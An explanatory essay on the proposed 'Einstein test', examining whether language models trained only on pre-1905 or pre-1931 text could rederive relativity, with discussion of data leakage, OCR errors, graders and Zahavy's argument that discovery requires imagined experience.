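Neither algebra nor measurement could have forced the reinterpretation of t′, and this is the step where a machine trained on old physics is most likely to stop. Every physicist whose writing it learned from treated time as universal or, like Poincaré, distinguished apparent time from an underlying universal time. A model that continued their text in their manner would keep the ether. To discard it, the model would have to depart from its sources' settled habit on the strength of an argument about explanation: two descriptions that no experiment can tell apart should not count as different. Hume and Mach had published such arguments, though about other matters.

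Einstein's theory depended on data to establish that c is finite. In 1910, Vladimir Ignatowski showed that the principle of relativity and the uniformity of space and time lead to the same transformations as Einstein's, but with one constant left open, a speed that all observers agree on. If that speed is infinite, the equations become Galileo's. Only measurement could establish that it was finite. Other people had made the necessary measurements, which included the work behind Maxwell's equations, Fizeau's experiment with light in moving water, and observations of how far telescopes must be tilted to compensate for the Earth's motion.

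In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons from radium and concluded that they were incompatible with the predictions that Lorentz and Einstein shared. A verifier that checked the theory against the best electron data of that year would have rejected it. Einstein kept the theory, and Alfred Bucherer's experiments supported it two years later.

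## Language models trained only on old texts

The Einstein test requires a machine whose training text contains no relativity. Ordinary language models learn from text that discusses it extensively, so a few researchers have built historical-cutoff models, which are trained from scratch only on text published before a chosen date. Michael Hla tested directly whether one of them, GPT-1900, could derive Einstein's physics. It produced some suggestive sentences on two problems but did not derive special relativity. These models are small, and later knowledge can leak into them in several ways, so neither the sentences nor the failure to derive relativity is strong evidence yet.

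### Who proposed the test

Thomas Wolf's March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* prompted much of the recent discussion. Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compared current models to students who excel at exams. He had been such a student, and was shocked to find during his doctorate that he could invent little that was not already in a book. He argued that exams and AI benchmarks reward answers to questions that somebody has already settled, while a breakthrough begins with a question nobody has asked or a doubt about something everybody accepts. His examples included special relativity and CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes. Wolf thought that models were mostly interpolating, or filling the gaps between things people already knew.

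Wolf suggested testing an existing model on a recent discovery that came too late for its training data, rather than training a model on old books. The existing model would have been trained on modern mathematics and trillions of tokens, which is impossible for a model with a historical cutoff. But Wolf estimated that there are one or two true paradigm shifts a year, and talks and preprints often reveal a result long before its official publication. A tester would therefore have few cases to choose from and little time to use each one.

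Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He described the test in a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), and said that today's systems clearly could not pass it and that one that could was still a few years away. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he made the proposal at the AI summit in New Delhi that month and that he expects a system to pass within the next decade. On other occasions he has set the cutoff earlier and asked for special relativity. Einstein had already published some steps towards general relativity by 1911, so a system with that cutoff would start with part of his work already done.

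Hassabis treats passing the test as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He also told his audience in India that scientific taste, the sense of which questions deserve attention, develops only through doing research, and that machines would need "active experimentation" to acquire it. On that view, we should expect a model trained only on text to fail. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his related complaint that current AI has a "goldfish brain", meaning that it can look something up on the internet but the model itself doesn't change.

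### A procedure for the test

In May 2026 five researchers in psychiatry, computer science and AI turned the idea into a procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The developers give a testing team the design of their system and the method by which they train it.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles all the knowledge available before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but may use no other outside knowledge.
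3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems scientists faced at the time, while trying not to point it towards the clues that later proved important.
4. A second group of experts acts as a research assistant. The system can request the result of an experiment, and the experts supply it if the experiment had been done or was feasible at the time. If it was not feasible, the system may design a different one, which the experts then have to carry out.
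5. The run ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The experts check the answer and compare it with the historical discovery.

To pass, the system has to produce a result formally equivalent to the historical one or go beyond it. The five researchers leave open how long a run may last, how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce and how to choose those breakthroughs. They also want a second version of the test, in which a system that has passed the first receives everything known today and has to find something new.

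The research assistant is the most original part of the procedure because it grounds the system through feedback, letting it test its ideas as well as read. It could also make the problem easier than the one Einstein faced. Einstein had no direct measurement of the speed of light from a moving source, but astronomers in 1904 were already observing double stars, which de Sitter later used to make his argument. A machine that requested those observations could have the answer at once. Data on fast electrons could instead mislead the machine. If it requested data on how they move, the assistant could provide Walter Kaufmann's figures, which seemed to refute Einstein's theory, or repeat the experiment with modern care and get figures that support it. The assistant would have to decide whether to give the machine the period's mistaken results.

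Special relativity also fits the pass criterion poorly, because a machine could copy the transformations from Lorentz's 1904 paper and claim formal equivalence. To prevent this, the committee would have to either end the collection before that paper or judge the machine's explanation of the equations. Judging the explanation would mean giving up the clear yes-or-no result that the test's proposers want.

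Their sample prompt for special relativity, which challenges the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light, shows how easily hindsight can influence a prompt. Time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was not an open problem in 1904. Nobody had observed it, and physicists came to regard it as a fact about time because of Einstein's theory. Including the term in the prompt would therefore reveal that time can vary with motion.

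### GPT-1900

Early models trained only on old texts often produced barely coherent writing. Popular Science describes a hobby model, trained on nineteenth-century London texts, that wrote about a protest in 1834 and mentioned Lord Palmerston but was not consistently coherent. Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, was more ambitious. Hla trained GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters (the network's adjustable values), on about 22 billion tokens of English books and newspapers, then took it through three more stages.

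He first continued next-token training on a collection of physics texts, so that physics made up a larger share of what the model had learned. He then trained it to answer questions, using conversations written by a modern language model. His model card for this stage, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, published under his Hugging Face account name, mhla, lists 32,489 conversations after he removed strong opinions, political positions and moral judgements that did not suit the period. Finally, he used reinforcement learning on physics problems, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader.

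The prompts for this last stage described experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model had to reason about why its physics failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, mhla's model card for one version, lists the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay among the topics. That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he names a later version, v11, as the best. He took v6 from step 385 of its training because its evaluation score peaked there. Choosing the step with the best evaluation score and then reporting that score makes the result look slightly better than it would on fresh problems.

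Hla reports that his model partly answered two problems. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size is proportional to the light's frequency. The other problem was the accelerating lift, a thought experiment about gravity that leads towards general relativity. Hla claims no success on special relativity, and he thinks the model is probably repeating plausible words rather than reasoning.

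His caution is justified. The statement that light carries energy in definite amounts contains part of the right explanation, but a model could produce it from the prompt and a few phrases common in chemistry, since chemists had written for a century about substances combining in definite amounts. A more convincing answer would state that the energy is proportional to the frequency and work out a consequence, such as that light below a certain frequency releases no electrons, however bright it is. A tester could then change the metal or the frequency and ask for a number, to check whether the model can use the explanation or has only produced a phrase that fits.

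The model can also handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, and both the problem and the answer have to fit within that limit. Einstein's relativity paper takes up about 30 printed pages. A short derivation of the Lorentz transformation would fit easily, but a long comparison of rival theories, like the one Einstein made before settling on his postulates, would not.

### Text from after 1900

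Hla states on his corpus's Hugging Face page that every document dates from before 1900. But in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a cleaner version of the model, he writes that he started from a new base because the standard one "includes some post-1900 data". He doesn't say how much there is or which texts it comes from. In the card for the question-answering stage, he also describes the added physics texts as dating from before 1905, although his own account of the project puts the limit at 1900. That stage led to v6 and v11, the versions trained on physics problems.

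A language model would have much less left to work out about the photoelectric effect if its training texts ended in 1904 rather than 1899. In December 1900 Max Planck introduced the idea that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts proportional to the frequency. In 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that the energy of the released electrons does not depend on the brightness of the light. Physics texts through the end of 1904 might include both results. The model's developer would still deserve credit if the model applied Planck's fixed amounts to light itself, as Einstein did.

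The lift is a separate case because Einstein first published the underlying idea in 1907, so the physics of 1899 and 1904 does not contain it. If the partial answer came from leakage (later knowledge reaching a model through its data, its prompts or training by a modern model), the base data would have to include material from 1907 or later. The phrase "some post-1900 data" is too vague to show whether it did.

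Hla could use the cleaner version to find out, giving it the same prompts, grader and amount of training, then having someone compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the clean version still produced partial answers, that would show the later texts were unnecessary. If it didn't, leakage would be the most likely explanation, although losing some of the training text could also have made the model weaker in general. The card describes a sequence that ends in reinforcement learning for discovery but gives no results for it. Even a successful rerun would still rely on the modern grader.

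Hla's filter for removing later texts can miss some of them and reject old texts. It rejects any document that contains an unmistakably modern term, such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor". It also rejects documents with at least five references to years after 1900, or with three or more ambiguous terms occurring together, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". A misdated popular lecture from 1912 about moving clocks and the ether could avoid all these terms, but the filter would reject a Victorian science book that discussed the radiation of heat, the nuclear matter of cells and a quantum of something, in the old Latin sense of an amount.

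### Other historical-cutoff models

Hla has also trained a model whose cutoff is closer to the date of special relativity. According to mhla's *GPT-1905*, it has the same size and design as GPT-1900 but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text published before 1905, which cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory. Hla reports no relativity test on the model card. The other main models have later cutoffs.

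| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Main measures against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1899, with some later text in the standard version | Filters for modern physics terms and later years |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | 1904 | Selection by publication date |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, in five versions | Dated texts and separate training for each cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Test events from before and after the cutoff; conversations tied to old documents |
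| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Classifier for anachronistic phrases; conversations drawn partly from old manuals |

Ranke-4B is a family of models, each trained on about 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Comparing models with different cutoffs provides a control. If the 1913 and 1929 versions answer a question about a discovery of the 1920s equally well, then either the discovery followed from older knowledge or later text leaked into the 1913 version's training data. If only the 1929 version answers well, the simplest explanation is that the answer was in its training text.

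Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern influence out of the stage that trained TypewriterLM to answer questions as well. They required the example answers to stay close to historical source documents, and they built a benchmark called History-Event to measure both competence and leakage. They report a score of 39 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. Some of the scenes are modern, which is unfair to a model trained on texts up to 1913, but the score suggests that such models are far from the sustained reasoning a new theory would take.

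*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Talkie cannot be used to test whether a model could derive relativity, because physicists had been discussing the theory for 25 years by then. Levine and colleagues quote Hassabis's question about a 1911 cutoff and propose inventions from after 1930 as tests, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They report no attempt at any of these tests.

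Researchers tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from 1991. Each model received some example programs and a new problem, which it had 100 attempts to solve. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

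Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model could also have learned from ordinary prose that opposites go together, and a single changed character is little evidence either way. The model also had 100 attempts, and a model that solves a problem once in every 100 tries on average has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100. Automatic tests then pick out the correct program. No comparable check exists for a new physical theory, so somebody who generated 100 theories would still have to recognise the good one. Nevertheless, this result demonstrates a skill beyond the training text more clearly than any of the relativity results, because no document from before 1931 contained Python.

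The group planned to release a larger model, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. At the end of May, the project's Hugging Face page, talkie, listed one collection, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Scarce and damaged text

Yann LeCun puts the training data of a large modern language model at 20 trillion tokens, about 900 times what GPT-1900 learned from and 77 times what talkie did. The difference affects general skill as well as factual knowledge, since a model learns to follow long arguments by seeing many examples of them. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Less text exists from before an earlier cutoff, and money can't add to what was written by then.

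Much of the available text contains errors because software had to convert it from printed pages, a process known as optical character recognition (OCR). In an 1886 newspaper in Hla's corpus, for example, "benefited" became "benented". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30 per cent of the performance of a model trained with the same computing power on versions typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

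Those averages come from 63 general evaluations, and scanning errors probably do more harm in physics. A reader can work out what "benented" should be from the rest of the sentence. If the scanner drops the exponents from v²/c², the result is still a legible formula, but it gives the effect of the earth's motion as one part in 10,000 instead of one part in 100 million. A model trained on equations that mostly had such errors would have trouble learning which steps of algebra are valid.

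Newer OCR systems built on language models read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into their transcriptions. Builders of historical-cutoff models therefore have to choose between transcription errors that weaken the model and corrections that may leak modern facts into its training data. The talkie group is building its own OCR system for old documents to avoid this.

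A model's cutoff year can also be a misleading guide to what it mainly learned from. Hla's corpus begins in the 1660s, so physics from the last decade before the cutoff is a small fraction of it. Talkie shows the effect. Asked for its vision of 2026, it described steamships connecting London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...*, although the German liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. The answer resembles a forecast from the middle of the nineteenth century more than one from 1930. A model with a 1904 cutoff may likewise answer as a physicist of 1870 would, unless further training or the prompt directs it to the latest work.

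### Leakage and hindsight

Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, yet an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through new introductions and footnotes in reprints of old books. The editor of a reprinted physics book, for example, is likely to explain in a footnote what Einstein later did with the book's ideas, and a model could learn the connection from that footnote.

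Modern influence is harder to filter out when it comes from training by a modern model, because there is no document to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during one stage, and the average rating it gave them for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In another stage, talkie learned from synthetic conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. If the judge could pass on a style without anyone intending it, it could also pass on a preference for certain ideas.

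A physics grader trained on relativity can pass much more information to the model it grades. If it marks each answer only as better or worse, each mark carries at most one bit, and specifying a letter of the alphabet takes fewer than five. A few thousand marks could therefore in principle encode several hundred letters, enough to state both of Einstein's postulates. Reinforcement learning transmits information far less efficiently than that, and it can only improve answers that the model already produces occasionally. But the marks that determine which answers improve still come from a grader that had the theory in its training data. A grader that checked only algebra and agreement with measurements made before the cutoff would avoid this problem, but it would have to accept Lorentz's ether theory along with Einstein's postulates.

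Whoever writes the prompt can introduce hindsight by choosing which of the many puzzles of 1900 to present, because we now know which ones mattered. Hla's choice of the photoelectric effect follows the order of modern textbooks. Einstein argued for packets of light mainly from the thermodynamics of radiation, and he used the photoelectric effect as one application near the end of his paper. Telling the model that existing physics cannot explain the experiment also rules out the most common response of the time, which was to look for an explanation within existing physics.

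Testers could reduce this by taking their prompts from the period. In a lecture of April 1900, Lord Kelvin named two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, which bears on special relativity. The other was a problem about how energy is shared among the parts of a body, which is connected with the origins of quantum theory. In 1904 Poincaré surveyed the principles of physics that seemed to be in danger. A prompt built from such surveys would reflect only the judgement of people who did not know the outcome, and it would include problems they ranked highly that led nowhere.

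### Which documents survive

A corpus that contains no later text can still reflect later judgements, because librarians and scanning projects chose what to preserve. Work that contributed to relativity became famous after 1905, so libraries kept it, publishers reprinted it and volunteers typed it out. Forgotten theories of the ether were less likely to be preserved. The surviving texts may therefore point towards relativity more strongly than the physics section of a library did in 1904.

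The language of the training data has the opposite effect and probably matters more at present. GPT-1905 was trained only on English text, mainly books and American newspapers. Much of the work that led to special relativity was in German or French, including the 1895 book by Lorentz that Einstein knew and Poincaré's papers on simultaneity. Lorentz's 1904 paper appeared in English, but in the proceedings of the Amsterdam academy, which book collections and newspaper archives wouldn't normally include. An English translation of Poincaré's survey came out in January 1905, just too late to be included. A model can't combine results that were missing from its training data, so anyone using these models for a serious attempt should first check that the papers of Lorentz, Poincaré, FitzGerald, and Michelson and Morley are in the data and legible.

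### How to read a pass or a failure

The present models were likely to fail whether or not the human ceiling exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of GPT-1900's size would have a 1 per cent chance of deriving special relativity if there were no ceiling, and no chance if there were one. Its probability of failing would be 99 per cent without a ceiling and 100 per cent with one, so a failure would raise the odds that a ceiling exists by a factor of only about 1.01.

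A pass would be hardly more informative while leakage remains likely. If later knowledge had a 5 per cent chance of producing a correct answer in either case, the probability of a pass would be about 6 per cent without a ceiling and 5 per cent with one, a ratio of 1.2. Reducing the chance of leakage to one in a thousand would raise that ratio to about 11. Better filtering would therefore be more useful at this stage than further impressive output from the model.

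Researchers can learn from a model's failure only if they know the model was capable of the work. For other purposes, Levine and colleagues built the kind of comparison this requires, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and computing power but trained on text from the web. The twin did better on standard evaluations, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two performed similarly in language comprehension and work with numbers. Researchers could give a twin of GPT-1905 Einstein's two postulates and ask it to derive the Lorentz transformation. If the twin failed, the historical model's failure would reflect its size and training and would not be evidence about the limits of old text. If the twin succeeded, and the historical model also succeeded when given the postulates but never proposed them itself, the obstacle would be abduction,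 the choice of a hypothesis, rather than deduction.

A Hacker News commenter described a similar pattern in reply to a question about models with early cutoffs. The commenter suggested that such a model might develop all the mathematics of general relativity and still attribute Mercury's odd motion to an unseen planet called Vulcan, as nineteenth-century astronomers did. The commenter thought that relativity and quantum mechanics would have required experiments from after the cutoff. That is mistaken for special relativity with a 1904 cutoff, because Fizeau and Michelson and Morley had already published their measurements.

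A clean pass would refute the human ceiling for this subject. To pass cleanly, the model must have had no later text and no grader that favoured relativity. It would have to produce the theory in response to a prompt taken from the period, and apply it correctly to cases the testers chose afterwards. A clean pass would also count heavily against the claim that a discoverer needs senses or a body, since the model would have worked only from other people's reports of what they saw. Researchers would still have to examine the model's internal workings to learn whether it had formed a world model of moving clocks and light or had reached the equations some other way.

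## General relativity and the claim that new axioms come from imagined experience

The claim that a discoverer needs senses has to rest on argument until a historical-cutoff model cleanly passes the Einstein test. Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof there, makes the most direct case for the claim in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). His case study is general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time rather than as a force. The argument has four steps.

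1. Induction, or finding patterns in data, improves a theory by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory of gravity made almost none.
2. Deduction starts from axioms, so it cannot produce them.
3. Einstein found his central axiom by imagining what a falling observer would experience.
4. A language model has no physical simulation in which to imagine such a thing, so it cannot take that step.

The conclusion combines the claim that a discoverer needs a world model with the claim that text alone cannot supply one.

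### Einstein's scheme and Peirce's three inferences

Zahavy's framework comes from Einstein's letter of 7 May 1952 to his friend Maurice Solovine. Einstein drew a diagram with sense experiences, E, at the bottom and a system of axioms, A, at the top. People deduce particular statements, S, from the axioms and compare them with experience. In the translation given in *Einstein's empirical axiom verification model*, there is "no logical route leading from the E's to the A's", only an intuitive connection that remains open to revision. Zahavy calls the step from E to A the jump. Einstein thought that comparing the statements with experience also required intuition. Zahavy added the idea of imagined sensations, which isn't in Einstein's scheme.

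Zahavy classifies the jump using three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction is inferring from a rule (all the beans in this bag are white) and a case (these beans came from the bag) that these beans are white. Induction is inferring the rule from beans that came from the bag and are white. Abduction is inferring from the rule and some white beans on the table that those beans came from the bag. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises.

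In the bean example the rule is already known, as it is when a doctor infers measles from a rash, whereas Einstein had to invent a rule. Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both cases, but his argument depends on the second, since he grants that models can infer hidden rules from a few examples in puzzles. In Peirce's later description of abduction, we observe a surprising fact C, notice that C would be expected if A were true, and so have reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that someone must already have thought of A before this inference can begin. Peirce's formula therefore explains why a hypothesis deserves a test but not how anyone thought of it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) similarly calls Zahavy's scheme "a starting point, not a foundation".

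### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's first step is directed at Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who described discovery as data compression in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). On this view, a scientist looks for a shorter program that reproduces the observations, and finds a subject interesting while the program is getting shorter. One common way to measure the total is

L(T) + L(D | T)

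where L(T) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory T, and L(D | T) is the number needed to record whatever the theory fails to predict in the data D. The second term is close to the loss that a language model's training already reduces, counted in bits.

Zahavy objects that in 1907 the second term, L(D | T), was already close to zero for gravity because Newton's laws predicted the planets' motions extremely well. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers could explain this with small additions, such as an unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the sun. Replacing Euclid's geometry would have made L(T) much longer and barely shortened L(D | T). Zahavy adds that although the finished theory is elegant, Einstein reached it through years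 of more complicated and mistaken equations, and a system that accepted only shorter descriptions would have rejected those equations.

The objection works against a learner that sees only planetary tables and accepts only changes that immediately improve compression, but it is weaker against one that has to compress all of physics. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so no consistent description can contain both unchanged. Zahavy acknowledges this conflict and thinks an AI system that searched the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find one like it.

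He also understates Mercury's importance. Einstein used the small discrepancy in Mercury's motion as a test throughout his work on general relativity. In December 1907 he wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain the discrepancy. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that his draft theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century. When his new equations gave the full amount in November 1915, he took it as strong confirmation.

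### What Zahavy concedes

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given the physical assumptions available to Einstein in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, and then Mercury's orbit from it. He thinks current systems could even have found the mistake that delayed Einstein. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrote down an expression for curvature very close to the final one, then rejected it because they thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law in weak, static fields. Their assumption about what a static field looks like was wrong. A program could find the faulty assumption by removing one after another and retesting the theory.

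This leaves the choice of assumptions as the obstacle, and Zahavy concentrates on one of them, the equivalence principle. He limits his claim to the physical sciences and suggests that in mathematics, the experience that axioms come from may itself be abstract.

### The lift

In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof would find no gravitational field in the immediate surroundings. Anything the person let go of would fall alongside and seem to float. In the reverse case, a rope pulls a closed cabin upwards through empty space with acceleration g. If someone inside releases a lead ball and a wooden one together, both reach the floor at the same time because the floor is moving up to meet them. The equivalence principle is the generalisation that, within a small region, no experiment can distinguish a uniform gravitational field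 from uniform acceleration.

The principle has a consequence for light that takes two lines to work out. Suppose a flash enters the accelerating cabin horizontally through one wall. To cross a cabin of width L it needs a time L/c, and in that time the floor rises by

½g(L/c)²

so an observer inside sees the light strike the far wall lower by this amount. By the equivalence principle, light must fall by the same amount in a cabin at rest on the earth. For a cabin 3 metres wide, the crossing takes a hundred-millionth of a second and the drop is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Across a cabin 300,000 kilometres wide, in which the crossing takes a second, the light would drop 4.9 metres.

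Zahavy describes Einstein's reasoning as manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by acting on something, in this case a mental model. He argues that Einstein identified acceleration with gravity because the imagined sensation of one matched the remembered sensation of the other. That may describe how the idea arose, but light crossing a lift falls by less than the width of a proton, so Einstein had to calculate this effect and could not have remembered it from experience.

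### Half the right answer

Einstein applied the principle to starlight passing the sun in 1911. One way to reproduce his result is to imagine a row of small cabins along the ray. Light that crosses a cabin of width L acquires a tilt of gL/c², where g is now the part of the sun's gravity at right angles to the ray. Adding these tilts along a path that just grazes the sun gives a total of

2GM/(c²R)

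where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and R its radius. That is 0.87 arcseconds; Einstein, using slightly different numbers, published 0.83. In November 1915 the finished theory gave 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds, exactly twice as much.

The 1911 calculation for each cabin is still correct in general relativity. The other half of the bending arises because space near the sun is curved, so the row of cabins does not line up as it would in Euclid's geometry. This cannot be detected from inside one small cabin. Zahavy lists the bending of light among the predictions that the thought experiment immediately yielded, but the experiment gave only half of the bending. Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to measure the bending at the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped him. Good photographs would have contradicted the figure Einstein had published. Results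 from British expeditions in 1919 favoured the larger value.

The equivalence principle also misled Einstein. Norton writes in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that it guided him well until it led him to a theory that violated the conservation of momentum. Einstein then turned the conservation of energy and momentum into a procedure for finding field equations. This gave him the equations of 1913, which Norton says flatly contradicted the equivalence principle. In *Einstein's Methods*, Norton describes a notebook from this period in which Einstein tried one method based on physical cases and another based on mathematical naturalness, and failed to make them agree. Einstein repeatedly changed his axioms as he worked out their consequences, so Zahavy separates the jump too cleanly from the deductions that follow it. A machine that could revise its assumptions in this way would be doing part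 of what Zahavy says it cannot do.

### Are thought experiments arguments?

Zahavy's argument requires imagined experience to contribute something that words could not. Norton denies this in *On Thought Experiments* (2004). He holds that thought experiments are "merely picturesque argumentation" that starts from premises and reaches a conclusion by ordinary inference, with details that make the case vivid but do not affect the result. One of his reasons is that thought experiments can go wrong, and *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) presents pairs of them that support opposite conclusions. He argues that if people can still use them reliably, some logic must distinguish the good ones from the bad, most likely the familiar logic of deduction and induction.

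The falling observer fits this account well. Experiments show that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so objects released by a falling observer stay beside the observer. They would do the same without gravity, so no experiment with moving bodies can distinguish the two situations. Newton had already proved essentially this in a corollary to his laws in the *Principia*, where he showed that bodies sharing the same acceleration move among themselves as if they had none. Einstein added that no experiment of any other kind, including one with light, can distinguish them either.

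That last step doesn't follow from the others, and imagination alone cannot justify it, since a person can picture light crossing the cabin in a straight line as easily as in a curved one. Einstein had taken a similar step in 1905, when he extended the principle of relativity from mechanics to electrodynamics, so his own earlier paper was a written precedent for the step that Zahavy thinks only a physical simulation could supply. He also could not have reached the first premise through imagination, because everyday experience suggests that heavy things fall faster, and it took experiments to show otherwise.

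Other philosophers think that the picture is part of how a thought experiment reaches its conclusion. Nancy Nersessian argues that a person who follows a thought experiment builds a mental model of the situation and runs it, as an engineer might run a small working model. Tamar Gendler's main example is Galileo's refutation of the view that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more and so should fall faster than either stone alone. An opponent could avoid the contradiction by proposing a special law for objects tied together. Gendler argues that picturing the stones makes such a law seem absurd, because the picture draws on knowledge of how things behave that nobody has put into a theory. Norton can reply that this knowledge is a premise that someone could write down.

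Norton is more convincing about what justifies the conclusion, but Nersessian and Gendler are more convincing about how people reach it. Einstein's testimony supports Nersessian and Gendler. He told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular. But a language model converts tokens into long lists of numbers and calculates with those rather than with words, so the absence of words from Einstein's thinking does not distinguish him from a machine.

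Even if discovery requires running a mental model, the model might not have to come from the senses. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes this point about Nersessian's historical cases, such as Maxwell's use of imaginary vortices to develop his theory of electromagnetism. Farmer suggests that a good diagram or change of coordinates can make a hidden relation easy to find for any user, human or not, but admits that the historical evidence fits both readings. Zahavy mainly assumes that a network cannot form a usable model of falling bodies from text, but he would have to show this to get from Einstein's psychology to a limit on language models.

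### Colour without sight

People blind from birth provide some evidence about how much a learner can understand without the relevant sense. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century of a studious blind man who thought he had grasped what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Later studies found much better understanding. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours were from their names alone. The judgements of people blind from early life produced an arrangement resembling the colour circle of the sighted.

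Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people knew about the appearance of animals. The participants ordered the animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour, the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If the blind participants had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they had instead inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat.

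In a second study in 2021, Kim, Bedny and others asked about the colours of objects more generally. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas were more likely to match in colour than two cars, gave similar explanations of why objects have their colours, and made similar predictions about invented objects. The blind participants had learned the explanatory structure through language better than the individual facts. A physicist needs that structure more than the sensation of yellow. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on Newton's optics.

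These results count against the idea that each concept requires its own sensory experience. They don't show that a learner could do without senses, because blind people touch, hear and move, and can build on that knowledge as Harnad's learner builds the idea of a zebra. Evidence closer to the case of a machine comes from a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which compared text-trained language models' internal representations of colour words with measurements of how people perceive colours and found a significant but incomplete match. Text therefore preserves at least some of the structure of colour, but capturing that structure is still far from deriving a new theory of light.

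### Routes without imagined experience

Zahavy's third step describes how one person found one principle, which would establish a requirement only if there were no other way to reach it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports an objection from another reply to Zahavy, that Richard Feynman later reached the same field equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum theory and supposed that a massless particle, the graviton, carries gravity. It then follows that all bodies fall at the same rate. An axiom in one theory can therefore be a theorem in another, so the second step of Zahavy's argument holds only for a fixed set of starting points. The counterexample is limited because Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for and used quantum theory that did not exist in 1915.

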